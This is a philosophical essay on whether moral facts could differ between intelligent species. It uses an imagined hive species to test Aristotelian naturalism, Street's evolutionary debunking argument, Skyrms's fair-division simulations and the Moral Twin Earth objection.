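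Explaining human suffering to the workers would not necessarily help either. Boyd observes that a nonhuman mind might work out what is good for human beings from a theory of human psychology, without sympathy. The workers could know exactly how much a raid would hurt the villagers and still see no reason to call it off.

### Cruel norms that sustain cooperation

If moral truths are the norms that best sustain cooperation, then a cruel norm that did this would be a moral truth. Slavery, honour killing and the binding of girls' feet all existed in societies that lasted a long time. These naturalists can't exclude such practices by definition, because they set out to identify the moral facts without using moral terms. (Max Barkhausen's related worry is that our moral evolution might have led us to endorse some other way of cooperating.)

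Isserow replies that a norm can survive even if it is far from the best available. Punishment can keep almost any norm in place, including one that harms everybody. Foot-binding, for example, began as a sign of status, because only wealthy families could afford to disable someone who might have worked. Once everyone did it, it no longer showed status and left everyone worse off. But a family that stopped on its own would have ruined its daughter's chances of marriage. Powerful people also spread beliefs that justify their power, and may come to accept those beliefs themselves.

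She then argues that norms that heavily discount the interests of large groups are unlikely to be near-optimal. Unfair treatment causes resentment, and controlling resentful people takes a lot of resources. Her examples include Saudi women who drove a convoy of cars through Riyadh to protest the ban on women driving, and Kristin Neff's finding that lower-middle-class Hindu women in India were highly critical of their lack of independence. A norm that people obey only because they fear the penalty tends to collapse when the penalty weakens. Rules against sex outside marriage, for example, lost much of their force once contraception was available and city life gave people more privacy.

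Isserow tests this on hunter-gatherers, some of whom have kept the peace by killing offenders. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm found reports of capital punishment in 24 of the 50 groups he studied. Isserow points out that shaming and ostracism were far more common responses, and that intimidation and repeated murder were among the offences that most often led to execution. She concludes that these norms were not obviously perverse, and that milder ones might well have worked better. But nearly half the groups reportedly used capital punishment, and nobody has shown that milder norms would have worked.

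Her argument is strongest when the victims are numerous and able to make trouble. It gives much less reason to protect a small, weak minority whom everyone else can mistreat with little risk to themselves. Many people would also say that slavery would have been wrong even if it had been the most stable arrangement possible.

Isserow allows that some naturalist theories may justify perverse norms, and says that this would be a reason to think those theories mistaken. This is a sensible test, but it uses our moral judgements to decide which natural facts are the moral ones. Hive philosophers who tested theories against their own judgements might reject any theory on which the autumn killing was wrong, and so settle on different natural facts.

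The reply also depends on human psychology, since humans resent oppression, which makes it unstable among them. The drones do not resent being killed and the workers do not grieve for them, so the killing causes almost no unrest in the colony. Suppose again that the drones come to dread death but are still too loyal to resist. On Boyd's theory, extended to the hive, the killing would become worse at once, because it would frustrate one of the drones' needs. On Sterelny and Fraser's theory, if fairness matters only because it keeps cooperation stable, the killing could remain right for as long as the drones stayed loyal.

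## Goodness as living well by the standards of one's own kind

Philosophers who follow Aristotle judge a creature by the standards of its kind. They think a person can be good or bad as a human being, much as a wolf can be good or bad as a wolf, and that moral virtue is part of being a good human being. If a loyal drone dreads death, they would first ask whether he is a good drone. His case is a problem for anyone who ties morality to cooperation, because his fear never disturbs the colony.

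### "Good" and "large"

A large flea is much smaller than a small elephant, so we can't tell whether an animal is large for its kind until we know what it is. Peter Geach, in *Good and Evil* (1956), argued that "good" works the same way, unlike "red". If you can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, together you know that it is a red car. You could not learn in this way that it was a good car, because a thing can't be just good, only a good car, a good knife or a good something else.

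What makes a knife good has little in common with what makes a stomach good. Some of Geach's contemporaries concluded from this that "good" mainly expresses approval. Geach replied by comparing "good" to "the square of". Each number has exactly one square, even though no single number multiplies every number into its square. Similarly, once we know what a knife is, which knives are good does not depend on anyone's tastes.

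Geach also thought it made no sense to ask whether an event was simply good or bad. Caesar's murder, he said, was a bad thing to happen to a living organism but a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him as a god. If Geach is right, we can ask whether death is a bad thing to happen to a drone, or whether the worker who killed him acted as a good worker would, but not whether his death is simply bad.

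Unlike knives, human beings have no obvious purpose. Geach admitted that it is much harder to get from "man" to "good man" than from "knife" to "good knife", and said only that he thought it could be done.

### Wolves hunt in packs

Michael Thompson approached the problem through the way we describe living things. Field guides and nature documentaries contain sentences such as "wolves hunt in packs" and "the bobcat breeds in spring", which describe a life form, the characteristic way a kind of organism lives. In *The Representation of Life*, an essay first published in 1995, Thompson argues that such sentences are not statistical claims. It is true that the mayfly breeds shortly before dying, although most mayflies die without breeding. Thompson (2007), in *Apprehending Human Form*, makes the same point with an invented jellyfish that lays hundreds of eggs. An expert will write that the egg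 develops into a polyp and then into an adult, even though the sea would soon be full of jellyfish if a sizable proportion of the eggs did so.

These statements also combine differently from percentages. If wolves have grey coats and wolves have yellow eyes, then wolves have grey coats and yellow eyes. But if 60 per cent of the wolves in a valley have grey coats and 60 per cent have yellow eyes, as few as 20 per cent may have both. The statements in a long enough list about the wolf might all be true even if no wolf has ever fitted every one of them.

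The statements also don't describe what happens when nothing interferes, because we need to know the life form to tell what counts as interference. A bobcat cub dies unless its mother nurses it, but nobody thinks her nursing interferes with its natural development.

Thompson uses life-form statements to explain what a natural defect is. If S is a kind of organism and F a feature, the rule is:

1. The S is F.
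2. This S is not F.
3. So this S is defective in that it is not F.

If the first line said "most S's are F", it would follow only that this one was unusual.

Philippa Foot, who developed these ideas into a theory of ethics, applied the rule more narrowly. In an interview in *The Grammar of Goodness* (Voorhoeve 2009), she compares two birds. A peacock needs a colourful tail to get a mate, so one without it is defective. A blue tit has a small blue patch on its tail that, as far as Foot knew, does nothing for the bird, so a blue tit without the patch would be odd but not defective. For plants and animals, then, the standards come from statements about how members of a species feed, defend themselves, develop and reproduce.

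### From wolves to human virtue

Foot turned to moral philosophy because of the news of the concentration camps in 1945. She wanted to tell a Nazi "we are right, and you are wrong", and to mean more than that their attitudes differed. But for a time she thought that moral considerations give reasons only to people with certain desires, such as a desire to help others, and she argued for this view in 1972 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Philippa Foot*, 2018). On this view, someone without those desires might be a villain but was not irrational.

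She gave up this view in *Natural Goodness* (2001), which includes the example of a wolf that eats with the pack but takes no part in the hunt. Wolves get their food by hunting together, so there is something wrong with this wolf, just as there is with one that can't hear properly. Levy (2009) points out that the free-riding wolf need not suffer for it, nor need a honeybee that finds nectar but does not dance to tell the others. Unusual circumstances do not change the standard. A slow deer is defective even on a day when a swift one runs into a trap, and Foot says a predator in a zoo may be better off with a defect such as a lack of fierceness.

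Human beings also depend on one another and need to rely on what others say and promise. Foot therefore thinks that someone who sees no reason to keep a promise has a defect too, in how they reason about what to do.

Rosalind Hursthouse fills in the standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she names four ends that characterise human life:

- survival;
- reproduction;
- characteristic enjoyment and freedom from pain;
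- the good functioning of the group.

She judges a social animal's body, emotions and actions by how well they serve these ends in the way typical of its species. The typical human way is to pursue them by reasoning. Courage, honesty and generosity are virtues if people who have them are well equipped to live this way.

### Good and defective members of the hive

A good worker of the hive species would defend the colony bravely and be honest about where she had found food. She would also be ready to kill her brothers, the drones, in the autumn, because the group depends on this to function well. A worker who hoarded honey for herself would have a defect of character, and so would one who spared a drone because she was fond of him.

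The killing also ends the drone's life, and survival is one of Hursthouse's ends. A list of ends doesn't settle which should give way, so a rational species has to reason about it. Suppose a worker discovers how to store twice as much honey, but her colony goes on killing drones out of habit. The killing would no longer serve any purpose in the hive, so a good worker would stop, and Sidgwick's superior bee might simply be one that had reasoned this way about storage.

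This account differs from those based on what individuals want in how it treats a worker with unusual desires. Suppose a worker is born with a human horror of killing. On Railton's theory, her distress is one of the things to weigh in deciding whether the killing is right. On Harman's, if nothing in hive morality moves her, the others can't properly say that she ought to take part. On Foot's, something is wrong with her, as with a wolf born with no sense of smell, and the hive's standard still applies to her.

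The same goes for human beings. Foot can say that Harman's contented hired killer ought not to kill, and that he reasons badly if he sees no reason to stop. She need not say the same of Harman's beings from outer space, because they belong to another kind.

Motivation still matters, but mainly through what is characteristic of the species. Human children need affection to grow up well and human adults grieve for their dead, so a good human life must allow for love and mourning. Hive workers do not grieve for drones, so a good life for them need not allow for mourning. The emotions typical of a kind help set its standard, which then applies to the emotions of each member. A man without sympathy is still judged by the human standard, because his lack of sympathy does not change what human beings are typically like.

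Suppose again that drones come to dread death. The first drone to feel this dread is merely odd if he still lets the workers kill him, but defective if his terror makes him fight them. After many generations, dread may become part of how drones live. If it does, their life form has changed, and the killing now frustrates their end of freedom from suffering, which it did not do before. On Railton's theory, the first drone's fear would already have counted in full.

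A drawback of Foot's approach is that a drone's fear counts for so little. *Foot's Grammar of Goodness*, a sympathetic study of her theory, argues that what is good *for* a living thing is inseparable from what makes it good *as* a member of its kind. A drone who submits to being killed is a good drone, so it seems to follow that submitting is good for him. This is just about believable if he hardly minds, but very hard to believe if he is terrified, even if he is the only drone who is.

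### A wolf that asks why

In *Two Sorts of Naturalism* (1995), the philosopher John McDowell imagines a wolf that acquires reason. It has always hunted with the pack because that is what wolves do. Now it can think of alternatives, such as hanging back and still taking its share of the meat, and it can ask why it should join in. Pointing out that wolves need to hunt together doesn't answer the question, because it doesn't follow that this wolf needs to, just as it doesn't follow from the fact that human beings have 32 teeth that any particular person has 32. The wolf might even agree that it would be defective by wolf standards if it hung back, and still wonder why it should care.

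Thompson's answer is that reasoning is one of the powers of a life form, as sight is. Being unable to see a tomato turn red may well be a sign of colour-blindness in a person, but it isn't a defect in a cat. What counts as reasoning well about what to do may likewise differ between species. If wolves could reason, and reasoning well for them required giving weight to the needs of the pack, a wolf that saw no point in hunting would be reasoning badly. If they instead reasoned only about how to get what each of them wants, hanging back might be quite sensible. Thompson thinks there could be a species of either sort.

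He would also question the set-up, because he holds that an individual can't have a power like thought if its kind lacks it. McDowell's wolf would have to belong to a species of reasoning wolves, and what it has reason to do would depend on what that species was like.

Geach thought "Why should I?" was a reasonable question, and that the only relevant answer appeals to something the questioner wants. Someone who doesn't play tennis has no use for advice on good tennis strokes. But everyone has to choose how to act, so whether a way of acting is bad matters to everyone, whatever else they want. This is plausible, but it shows only that McDowell's wolf wants to act well, not that it wants to act well *as a wolf*, which is the part the wolf doubts.

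Foot thinks the doubt is confused. As Voorhoeve explains her view, recognising and acting on moral reasons is part of being rational, and someone who asks why they should do what it is rational to do is asking for a reason when there are none left to give. The free-rider is wrong, but nobody can prove it to him from premises he already accepts. In an appendix to *The Representation of Life*, Thompson similarly allows that our confidence in justice must at some level be "groundless", and he points out that McDowell believes this too. McDowell's wolf example therefore refutes any attempt to justify morality from facts about a species that an outsider could know. It is a much weaker objection to Foot if Thompson is right that she should not have been attempting this.

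### Vices that are characteristic of human beings

The theory gives less plausible results for human beings than for wolves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that it seems characteristic of human beings to destroy their environment, fight wars over ideology and care about few people besides their family and friends. If so, Thompson's rule implies that something is wrong with a peacemaker. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre adds that a minority of promise-breakers could persist indefinitely in a human population.

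Thompson replies that humanity's violent history does not refute the claim that justice belongs to human nature, just as the failure of most jellyfish eggs to develop does not refute an expert's account of how the egg develops. He is right that frequency proves nothing here, but the cases differ. Being eaten by a fish is something that happens to a jellyfish egg, whereas people plan wars, train for them and sometimes gain land and safety by them. A naturalist from another planet might well record that "human beings make war on their neighbours" alongside "wolves hunt in packs", and it is not obvious what would make the first entry false. Tim Lewens presses this difficulty in *Species natures*. He suggests that we may have to think in terms of life forms to describe organisms at all, but that this would not show that life forms exist in nature.

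Most defenders of the theory appeal to reason at this point. They argue that human beings characteristically live by deliberating, so the human way of life is the one a person with good practical judgement would lead. Since such a person would not fight ideological wars, these wars are not characteristic of human life in the relevant sense.

This gives the right answer, but it looks circular. The theory was supposed to explain what a good person is by describing how human beings live, but that description now relies on a view of what a good person would do. Thompson accepts that we can only judge what is characteristic of human beings by using our own practical judgements, which come from our upbringing. This does not alarm him, because he thinks we know some things about our own kind without observing it. A man carrying a camera upstairs knows what he is doing without watching himself, although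 someone else would have to look. Thompson suggests that people might know in a similar way that justice matters to them, while a Martian would have to study them to find out.

People may well know from the inside how human beings ought to live, but they can mistake prejudice for this knowledge. Slave-owners who thought about the question generally accepted slavery. If hive bees had philosophers, they would consult their own sense of what a good worker does and conclude that she kills her brothers. They too would have no other kind of evidence to check that conclusion against.

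### Mutants, aliens and the Great Red Dragon

In *Aristotelian Naturalism vs. Mutants, Aliens, and the Great Red Dragon*, Woodcock (2018) argues that Foot's defenders can't say whom human morality binds without undoing one of their replies to other objections. His first case is a mutant, an ancestor of ours born with more sympathy than its kind then had. If the standard was how its kind lived at the time, this animal was defective, although the same trait is now a virtue. Defenders can answer that a life form is more than what is typical at one moment, and that we can revise our account of it when a new trait appears, but they have to accept that what is good for a kind can change. *Changing Our Nature* discusses whether moral facts grounded in the human life form could be objective without being immutable. The case of the drones suggests that they could, since there may be a fact about how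 drones live in each period.

Woodcock's second case is intelligent aliens who closely resemble us. It seems odd that a theory of human goodness should leave open whether these aliens must be honest or fair. He thinks defenders of the theory should reply that each species has its own norms, which will probably overlap when the species live in similar ways.

His third case is a human being, Francis Dolarhyde, the murderer in Thomas Harris's novel *Red Dragon*. Dolarhyde believes that he is turning into something greater than a man and that his victims matter no more than slugs. Woodcock argues that defenders can't reply that Dolarhyde has a human body and human genes, because they dealt with the mutants by denying that biology decides what a life form is. They also can't say that all rational beings have the same duties, since they have just said that aliens may have different ones. He thinks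 they therefore can't rule out Dolarhyde's interpretation of himself as the first member of a new species with its own standards.

This treats two questions as one: who belongs to a kind, and how its members should live. Biology might settle the first, for instance by ancestry, even if it does not settle the second. Thompson's theory offers another reply. In his view, when I think of "my kind", I refer to whatever life form makes that thought possible, just as "I" refers to whoever is thinking. A man who believes he is Napoleon still refers to himself when he says "I". Dolarhyde's power to think is a human power, so human standards apply to him whatever he believes.

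Mutants are a harder objection to dismiss. Suppose a woman is born without sympathy and has children like her, and after a thousand generations her descendants live well together without it. She was presumably defective as a human being, though her descendants presumably are not. There may have been no single generation in which lacking sympathy stopped being a defect, and Hull's doubts about species natures apply to everyone in between. It would be unclear whether cruelty was a vice for them. This is a weakness in the theory's account of the human species, but it does not excuse cruelty in anyone alive today, since nobody now seems to be in that position.

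### Whether reason differs between species

Defenders of the theory use reason to explain why the free-riding wolf is wrong, and again to exclude war from the human way of life. A follower of Kant will say that reason alone now explains these judgments. If reason as such forbids ideological war, it forbids it to every rational being, human or not. Woodcock says that the theory would then be Kantian ethics with "a lofty but dispensable taxonomic backstory". A hive worker reasons as well as we do, so if reason as such also forbids killing an innocent brother to save food, the autumn killing is wrong whatever the nature of the hive.

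Thompson avoids this by denying that reason requires the same of everyone. He expects reasoning from ends to means in every creature that can reason about what to do, but nothing more. He compares this with language. Any language must have something like subjects and predicates, but a language might lack a word for "I", and perhaps only a human language would be defective without one. Similarly, treating a promise as a reason or taking account of one's own distant future may belong to human beings and not to every reasoning species. Kant thought that anything capable of practical reasoning must be subject to his moral law, and some followers of Hume think that all practical reasoning is about means. Thompson thinks nobody is in a position to make such claims about every possible mind.

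In Plato's dialogues, Thrasymachus and Callicles argue that ordinary justice is mere convention and that taking it seriously is a vice. Thompson thinks they are wrong about human beings but accepts that they might be "exactly right" about Martians. He adds that we have no more idea what would count as a reason for a Martian than what would count as good eyesight in one.

The theory can therefore remain species-relative, but reason is then no independent test for distinguishing a species' virtues from its vices. A human philosopher who calls ideological war unreasonable can only mean that it is unreasonable for human beings, and how human beings should reason was part of the dispute.

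Some standards of reasoning, such as consistency and respect for evidence, seem to apply to any species. They count against many ideological wars, which depend on false beliefs, and against the colony that killed a third of its workers because of a mistaken theory of disease. But a colony that kills its drones because it understands what winter will be like has made no such mistake, and neither has a man who knows how much strangers suffer and helps only his own family. Anyone who says that the man is wrong and the colony is not must rely on a claim about what human beings in particular are like at their best.

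## Would other intelligent species have the same moral facts?

Even if all intelligent species must respect evidence and avoid contradicting themselves, some may have no reason to keep promises or not to kill their brothers. If moral facts depend on a species' nature, whether other intelligent species would share ours is partly a question of biology. Some philosophers think evolution could have given intelligent creatures values very unlike ours, while others think only creatures rather like us could have become moral.

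### If we had evolved like lions

Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what human beings value. People in very different cultures think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that a favour is a reason to do one in return. Creatures who lived by the opposite judgments, that they owed more to strangers or that a favour was a reason to harm its giver, would have left few descendants.

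She thinks people inherit unreflective feelings that something is called for, like the pull a bird feels towards feeding its chicks, rather than moral judgments as such. People can think about these feelings and reject some of them. But if the feelings had been very different, she argues, the judgments people reached by reflection would have been different too.

She imagines that we had evolved more like certain other animals. If we were like lions, males would often feel that they ought to kill offspring that were not their own, and the mothers would not hold it against them. If we were like bonobos, we would feel that all kinds of circumstances called for sex with all kinds of partners. If we were like social insects, we might devote ourselves to the community and value our own survival only so far as it was useful to others. This last case is similar to the hive species.

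Street admits that her evolutionary claims are speculative, and *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* questions whether natural selection produced human morality at all. But the case for divergence doesn't depend on natural selection having produced it. If morality is a by-product of other human traits, a species without those traits might still have developed different values.

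### The dilemma for realists

Street uses this history against moral realists in the strict sense, who think some truths about value do not depend on our attitudes at all. She asks them how evolution's influence on our values relates to these truths.

In "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value", Sharon Street considers the possibility that evolution's influence on our values had no relation to the moral facts. Our values would then match those facts only by luck, as a boat pushed by wind and tide would reach Bermuda only by luck. Street argues that careful thought wouldn't solve this problem, because we can only test a value judgment against other value judgments, which have the same evolutionary history.

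Sharon Street treats the claim that our ancestors had more children because they could recognise truths about value as a scientific hypothesis, and she thinks there is a better one. Ancestors who felt that they should look after their children tended to do so, and more of their children survived. This explanation works whether or not the feeling was correct. It also explains why people so readily treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. Many people now think this tendency is mistaken, so realists can hardly say that it evolved because our ancestors recognised a moral truth.

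### Whether evolution changed the facts too

*Street's Evolutionary Debunking Argument* replies that evolution has changed which moral truths apply to us. This reply assumes that moral truths concern the ends of the creatures they apply to. Different kinds of creature have different ends, so there may be many moral truths that do not apply to human beings. The paper's example is an alien species that can reproduce only by incest. It would be odd to say that these aliens act wrongly when they do so, though murder might be as wrong for them as for us. On this view, our ancestors did not have to detect moral truths that existed before them. Evolution made us what we are, and we can find out which moral truths apply to us by reflecting on our own nature.

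How well species-relative moral facts answer Street's Darwinian dilemma depends on what is supposed to determine those facts. Street discusses naturalists who hold that the facts about value would have been different if our evaluative attitudes had been different. She agrees that they escape her dilemma but calls them antirealists. She includes Railton's account of a person's good, because she reads it as implying that a long life is good for someone only if, fully informed, they would want to want it. Someone who defends species-relative facts that depend on attitudes in this way can accept her whole argument and disagree only about whether to call the view realism.

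The dilemma is harder to escape for theories based on needs, cooperation or life forms. Even if a species' nature and circumstances fix its moral facts, we still need to know how they do so. Someone who says that the moral facts are the norms that sustain cooperation, rather than the norms that spread a species' genes, needs a reason for that choice. As Street points out, naturalists usually choose the theory that best fits the moral judgments they are surest of, such as that Hitler was depraved. But evolution influenced those judgments too. According to *Street's Evolutionary Debunking Argument*, she gave much the same reply to Copp's argument that human societies had reached fairly accurate moral beliefs by working out codes that promote peace and stability.

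The species-relative reply therefore explains how human beings could know the moral facts about themselves if they already had the right theory of what moral facts are, but not how they could know that the theory was right. Realists may answer that nobody can check whether moral judgments are reliable without relying on some of them. That seems true, but it doesn't help anyone choose between their theory and the one hive philosophers would reach in the same way.

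### Barkhausen's objection

Barkhausen (2016), in *Reductionist Moral Realism and the Contingency of Moral Evolution*, argues that naturalists can explain why our moral beliefs are reliable only by accepting repugnant moral conclusions. Such an argument might use a case in which our ancestors lived like lions, and their intelligent descendants think it right for a man to kill his new wife's children. If the moral facts were the same in that case, these people would be badly wrong, and it looks like luck that we are not. If the moral facts were different to suit them, their beliefs would be as reliable as ours, but it would be right for them to kill the children.

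Species-relative realists can reduce the difficulty by allowing that a species could be wrong about some moral questions. On Railton's theory, the children's interests count equally, so killing them would be wrong if the children had as much to lose as human children do. The lion people would then be mistaken about the killing but might be right about lying or theft. Sterelny and Fraser likewise don't claim that human moral thinking is right about everything.

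This seems the most sensible answer, but if a whole species could be wrong about killing children because of how it evolved, humans could be wrong about something just as important for the same reason. Favouring one's own group is an obvious candidate. The more firmly realists insist that the lion people would be wrong, the less confident they can be about human moral beliefs that evolution explains equally well.

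### Whether a radically different morality is conceivable

The historian of science Robert Richards (not the Richards who compared values to poisonous mushrooms) thinks the whole discussion rests on a mistake. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked why nobody has contacted us if the universe is likely to contain so much intelligent life. In *The Fermi Paradox in Evolutionary Ethics*, Richards (2019) similarly asks why there are not several moral systems. He agrees with Darwin that our moral capacity evolved, but he holds that our moral judgments are objective and bind everyone, and that we cannot coherently conceive of a fundamentally different moral system, either in aliens or in ourselves. He thinks Ruse and Wilson were wrong to believe they had imagined one.

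The hive species looks like a counterexample. A defender of Richards could answer that hive morality is not *fundamentally* different from ours. The workers put the good of their community before their own, as many human moralities tell people to, and differ from us only in what they think the community's good requires.

This answer has some merit. Street mentions the possible judgment that something's being purple is a reason to scream at it. If a species made only judgments like that, we would probably say it had no morality rather than a strange one. Perhaps we can recognise a set of rules as a morality only if it has something in common with ours. But then the agreement comes partly from how we use the word "morality". Like the very general values that Curry and colleagues found, it is also compatible with the autumn killing.

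### What it takes to become a moral species

In *Robust Ethics*, Erik Wielenberg grants that a radically different moral species is conceivable but doubts that evolution would produce one. He is a moral realist but not a naturalist, since he thinks the basic moral truths are brute facts. Searle (2015), in *Would AI and Aliens be Moral in a Godless Universe?*, quotes his reply to the examples of the lions, bonobos and insects. Wielenberg argues that human children depend on adults for so long that their parents need each other's help, and usually other people's too. Lions and bonobos have no families of this kind, so a species that makes moral judgments may need a very different evolutionary history from theirs. He says social insects differ from us so much that it is hard to tell whether the laws of nature would allow a moral species like them.

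This is weak evidence for convergence, because it comes from one species. Long childhoods may have helped make humans moral, but that doesn't show that nothing else could have. We don't know whether an intelligent hive species is possible, but that isn't evidence that it is impossible. Naked mole rats, which are mammals, live in colonies with a single breeding queen, so hive breeding is not confined to insects.

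Searle objects that Wielenberg's view might make humans the only creatures who can perceive moral truth. He suggests that another species might pass knowledge directly to its young, and that artificial intelligences could copy what they had learned to one another without any childhood. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) considers AI systems that could work out their own moral principles, intend to act on them and revise them. Lu argues that theories written with humans in mind might need substantial changes to apply to such systems.

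Moral Apologetics' *Sweeping Contingency Under the Rug (Part 4)* accepts Wielenberg's point that being able to imagine an evolutionary path doesn't make it possible. But evolution has in fact branched in many directions, and the article argues that it is hard to see why none of them could lead to minds like ours with different moral beliefs.

Smith (2014), in *Manifest Complexity*, argues more broadly for convergence. Mutations are random, but natural selection is not. Fish may share a body shape because it is the best one for moving through water, in which case we should expect something similar in the seas of other planets. Smith thinks that flexible social life, reason and culture likewise tend to evolve together. Primates and crows are good at solving problems and mostly live in groups. Dolphins' brains grew much larger relative to their bodies at about the time dolphins became social.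 Octopuses are clever and were thought to live alone, though there is evidence that they can recognise one another.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect the three to go together. Creatures that can reason and cooperate will usually outcompete solitary ones, and groups that teach their discoveries to their young will outcompete those that don't. This is plausible, but all our evidence comes from one planet.

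Smith leaves real social insects out of the argument because their cooperation depends on close kinship and fixed responses. But the hive species can argue, plan and change its customs, so it has all three traits even though its members care mostly about their relatives. To rule it out, one would have to show that creatures who can reason this well must come to care about others besides their kin, and the comparison of brains and social groups doesn't show this.

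### How often fair division evolves

Researchers can rerun a computer model from a different starting point, which they can't do with the history of life on Earth. In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), the philosopher Brian Skyrms simulated individuals who meet in pairs to divide a cake. Each demands a share. If the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, both get what they asked for, and otherwise neither gets anything. The individuals don't reason or have any idea of justice. They inherit their demands, and demands that bring in more cake become more common in the next generation.

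Everyone ended up demanding half the cake in about 62 per cent of 10,000 runs with ten slices, random pairing and a random starting mixture of demands. Most of the other runs ended with a mixture of greedy individuals, who demanded six slices, and modest ones, who demanded four.

A little arithmetic shows why that mixture lasts. Suppose two thirds of the population are modest and one third are greedy. The average results are:

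- demanding four slices: 4, because this demand always succeeds;
- demanding six slices: ⅔ × 6 = 4, because it succeeds only against the modest;
- demanding five slices: ⅔ × 5 ≈ 3.3, for the same reason.

A newcomer who asked for a fair share would do worse than everyone else, even though the whole population would be better off if they all asked for one.

Fair division does better when individuals tend to meet others like themselves, because two who each demand half can share the whole cake, while two who each demand more than half get nothing. If one meeting in seven were between individuals who made the same demand, and the rest were random, newcomers who demanded half could spread through the mixed population. Relatives who live together, as in a hive, would probably meet their own type at least that often.

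The simulations show that equal division can evolve without a human psychology, which is good evidence that something like it could arise elsewhere. The 62 per cent figure depends on the rules of the game and on how the program chose the starting mixtures, so it isn't the probability that an alien species would be fair. The players also have equally good claims to the cake, whereas a queen, a worker and a drone have quite different roles. The model predicts only what individuals will do, so deriving a moral fact from it requires a theory such as Sterelny and Fraser's.

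### Whether other animals object to unequal rewards

Smith cites the apparent sense of fairness in other primates as a sign that the emotions behind ethics are older than ethics. In a typical experiment, two monkeys do the same task, but one gets a piece of cucumber and the other gets a grape. If the first monkey refuses the cucumber more often than when both get cucumber, it seems to be objecting to the inequality, though it may just be disappointed at not getting the grape it saw.

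Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. In *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024) combined 23 studies in which animals could accept or reject a reward, with 60,430 observations from 18 species. Overall, they found no evidence that the animals objected to getting less than a partner.

The result makes it harder to claim that a sense of fairness is widespread among social animals. If humans are the only species that has one, we can't tell whether social intelligence usually produces it or whether it is an accident of our own history. But the result doesn't show that other intelligent species would accept unfair shares, because none of the animals studied can argue about who deserves what, and minding that one has less than another is only a small part of caring about fairness.

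There is better evidence that other animals respond to each other's distress. Fitzpatrick's *Animal Morality* describes a 1964 study in which rhesus monkeys refused to press a lever for food once they found that it also gave another monkey an electric shock. Some nearly starved. They may have felt sympathy, or they may only have disliked the other monkey's reaction. Chimpanzee bystanders protest loudly and intervene when the victim of a fight is an infant. But most of the animals in this research are mammals, so they may resemble us because of common ancestry. Ravens, which some researchers also credit with a kind of morality, are more useful for guessing about life elsewhere because they are much more distantly related to us.

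Fitzpatrick also discusses Marc Bekoff and Jessica Pierce, who think that many social mammals have a morality and that its content is "species-relative". They mean that chimpanzees probably follow different norms from wolves. This is a claim about animal behaviour, and it doesn't settle whether the moral facts also differ between species.

### Members and outsiders

Nearly all the evidence for convergence concerns how members of a group treat each other. An intelligent species that lived in groups would probably need some way to restrain violence and encourage help, whatever its members looked like. But that need gives little reason to expect concern for outsiders. *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking* (Koon 2021) cites work suggesting that the human moral sense evolved mainly to promote cooperation within small tribes. The same process could just as well produce creatures that are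 kind to their own group and ruthless toward outsiders.

A change to the cake game shows how this could happen. Suppose some players are red and others green, and everyone can see each player's colour. Players of the same colour always split the cake equally. When a red meets a green, the red demands six slices and the green four. No one can do better by changing only their own demand, so the custom can last indefinitely. Human beings and hive workers would be even easier to tell apart.

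Smith also expects any species with flexible social life, reason and culture to regard creatures with those capacities as valuable in themselves, and to put the interests of creatures "like themselves" first. Smith applies this phrase to every creature with the three capacities, including aliens. But a hive worker might think that only members of her own colony were like her in any way that mattered, and the evidence that the capacities evolve together doesn't show that she would be wrong.

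Reasoning might still widen the worker's concern. A human who thinks her own pain matters because of how it feels can see that a stranger's pain feels much the same. If the worker thinks about her pain in this way, she may come to care about the villagers' pain too. But if she is more like the insects in Street's example, she may think her pain matters only because an injured worker is less useful to the colony. She could then consistently conclude that a villager's pain does not matter, because villagers are of no use to the colony.

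## When two species use the word "right", can they disagree?

Suppose a villager tells a hive worker that killing her brother was wrong, and the worker, who has learned English, replies that it was right. They seem to contradict each other. But if each species has its own moral facts, both statements may be true, and then it is unclear what the two are arguing about. Philosophers have discussed this problem mainly as an objection to Boyd, whose moral realism relies on a theory of how words refer to things.

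### Boyd's theory of reference and Twin Earth

Boyd needed such a theory to answer G. E. Moore. Moore argued that "good" can't mean, say, "pleasant", because people who understand both words can still sensibly ask whether pleasure is good, whereas nobody who understands the word "bachelor" asks whether a bachelor is unmarried. Boyd replied, as Freiman explains in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* (2014), that two words can refer to the same thing even if thinking about their meanings would never reveal it. For example, people talked about water for thousands of years before anyone discovered that it was H2O.

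On Boyd's theory, a word refers to a kind of thing when that kind causally influences people's use of the word so that, over time, what they say tends to become roughly true of the kind. For example, people can usually recognise water, they pass on mostly true beliefs about it to their children, and they defer to chemists in difficult cases. Water therefore *causally regulates* their use of "water". Boyd thinks "good" works the same way. People can often tell when a friend is lonely or a town is badly run, and they learn from experience what helps, so what they call good comes to roughly match what meets human needs.

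Hilary Putnam had supported this kind of theory with a thought experiment. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is XYZ, a different compound from H2O that looks and tastes the same and quenches thirst equally well. The inhabitants call it "water". Putnam held that their word refers to XYZ and ours to H2O, and that this was already so in 1750, before anyone on either planet knew modern chemistry. If a traveller from Earth said that a glass of XYZ was not water and her host said that it was, a chemist could end the argument by explaining that they were using the word for different compounds, so each had been right in their own language.

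### Moral Twin Earth

Horgan and Timmons object that moral words don't behave like this. In 1991 they described Moral Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like ours whose inhabitants also use "right" and "wrong" to judge actions and institutions. The inhabitants usually act on these judgments and think they matter a great deal. Horgan and Timmons suppose that the use of "right" is regulated by the properties of some consequentialist theory on Earth, but by those of a deontological theory on Moral Twin Earth, on which some actions are wrong even if their results are good. This is because of a species-wide difference in temperament. The people of Moral Twin Earth feel guilt more intensely than we do and sympathy less intensely.

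Imagine that a woman has promised her dying father to spend his savings on a monument, and now wonders whether to give the money to a clinic. Someone from Earth, who feels for the patients, says that it would be right to give it to the clinic. Someone from Moral Twin Earth, who would feel terrible about breaking the promise, says that it would be wrong. The argument against Boyd is as follows:

1. On Boyd's theory, "right" refers in each community to whatever property causally regulates its use there.
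2. Different properties regulate its use on Earth and on Moral Twin Earth.
3. So, on Boyd's theory, the two communities mean different things by "right".
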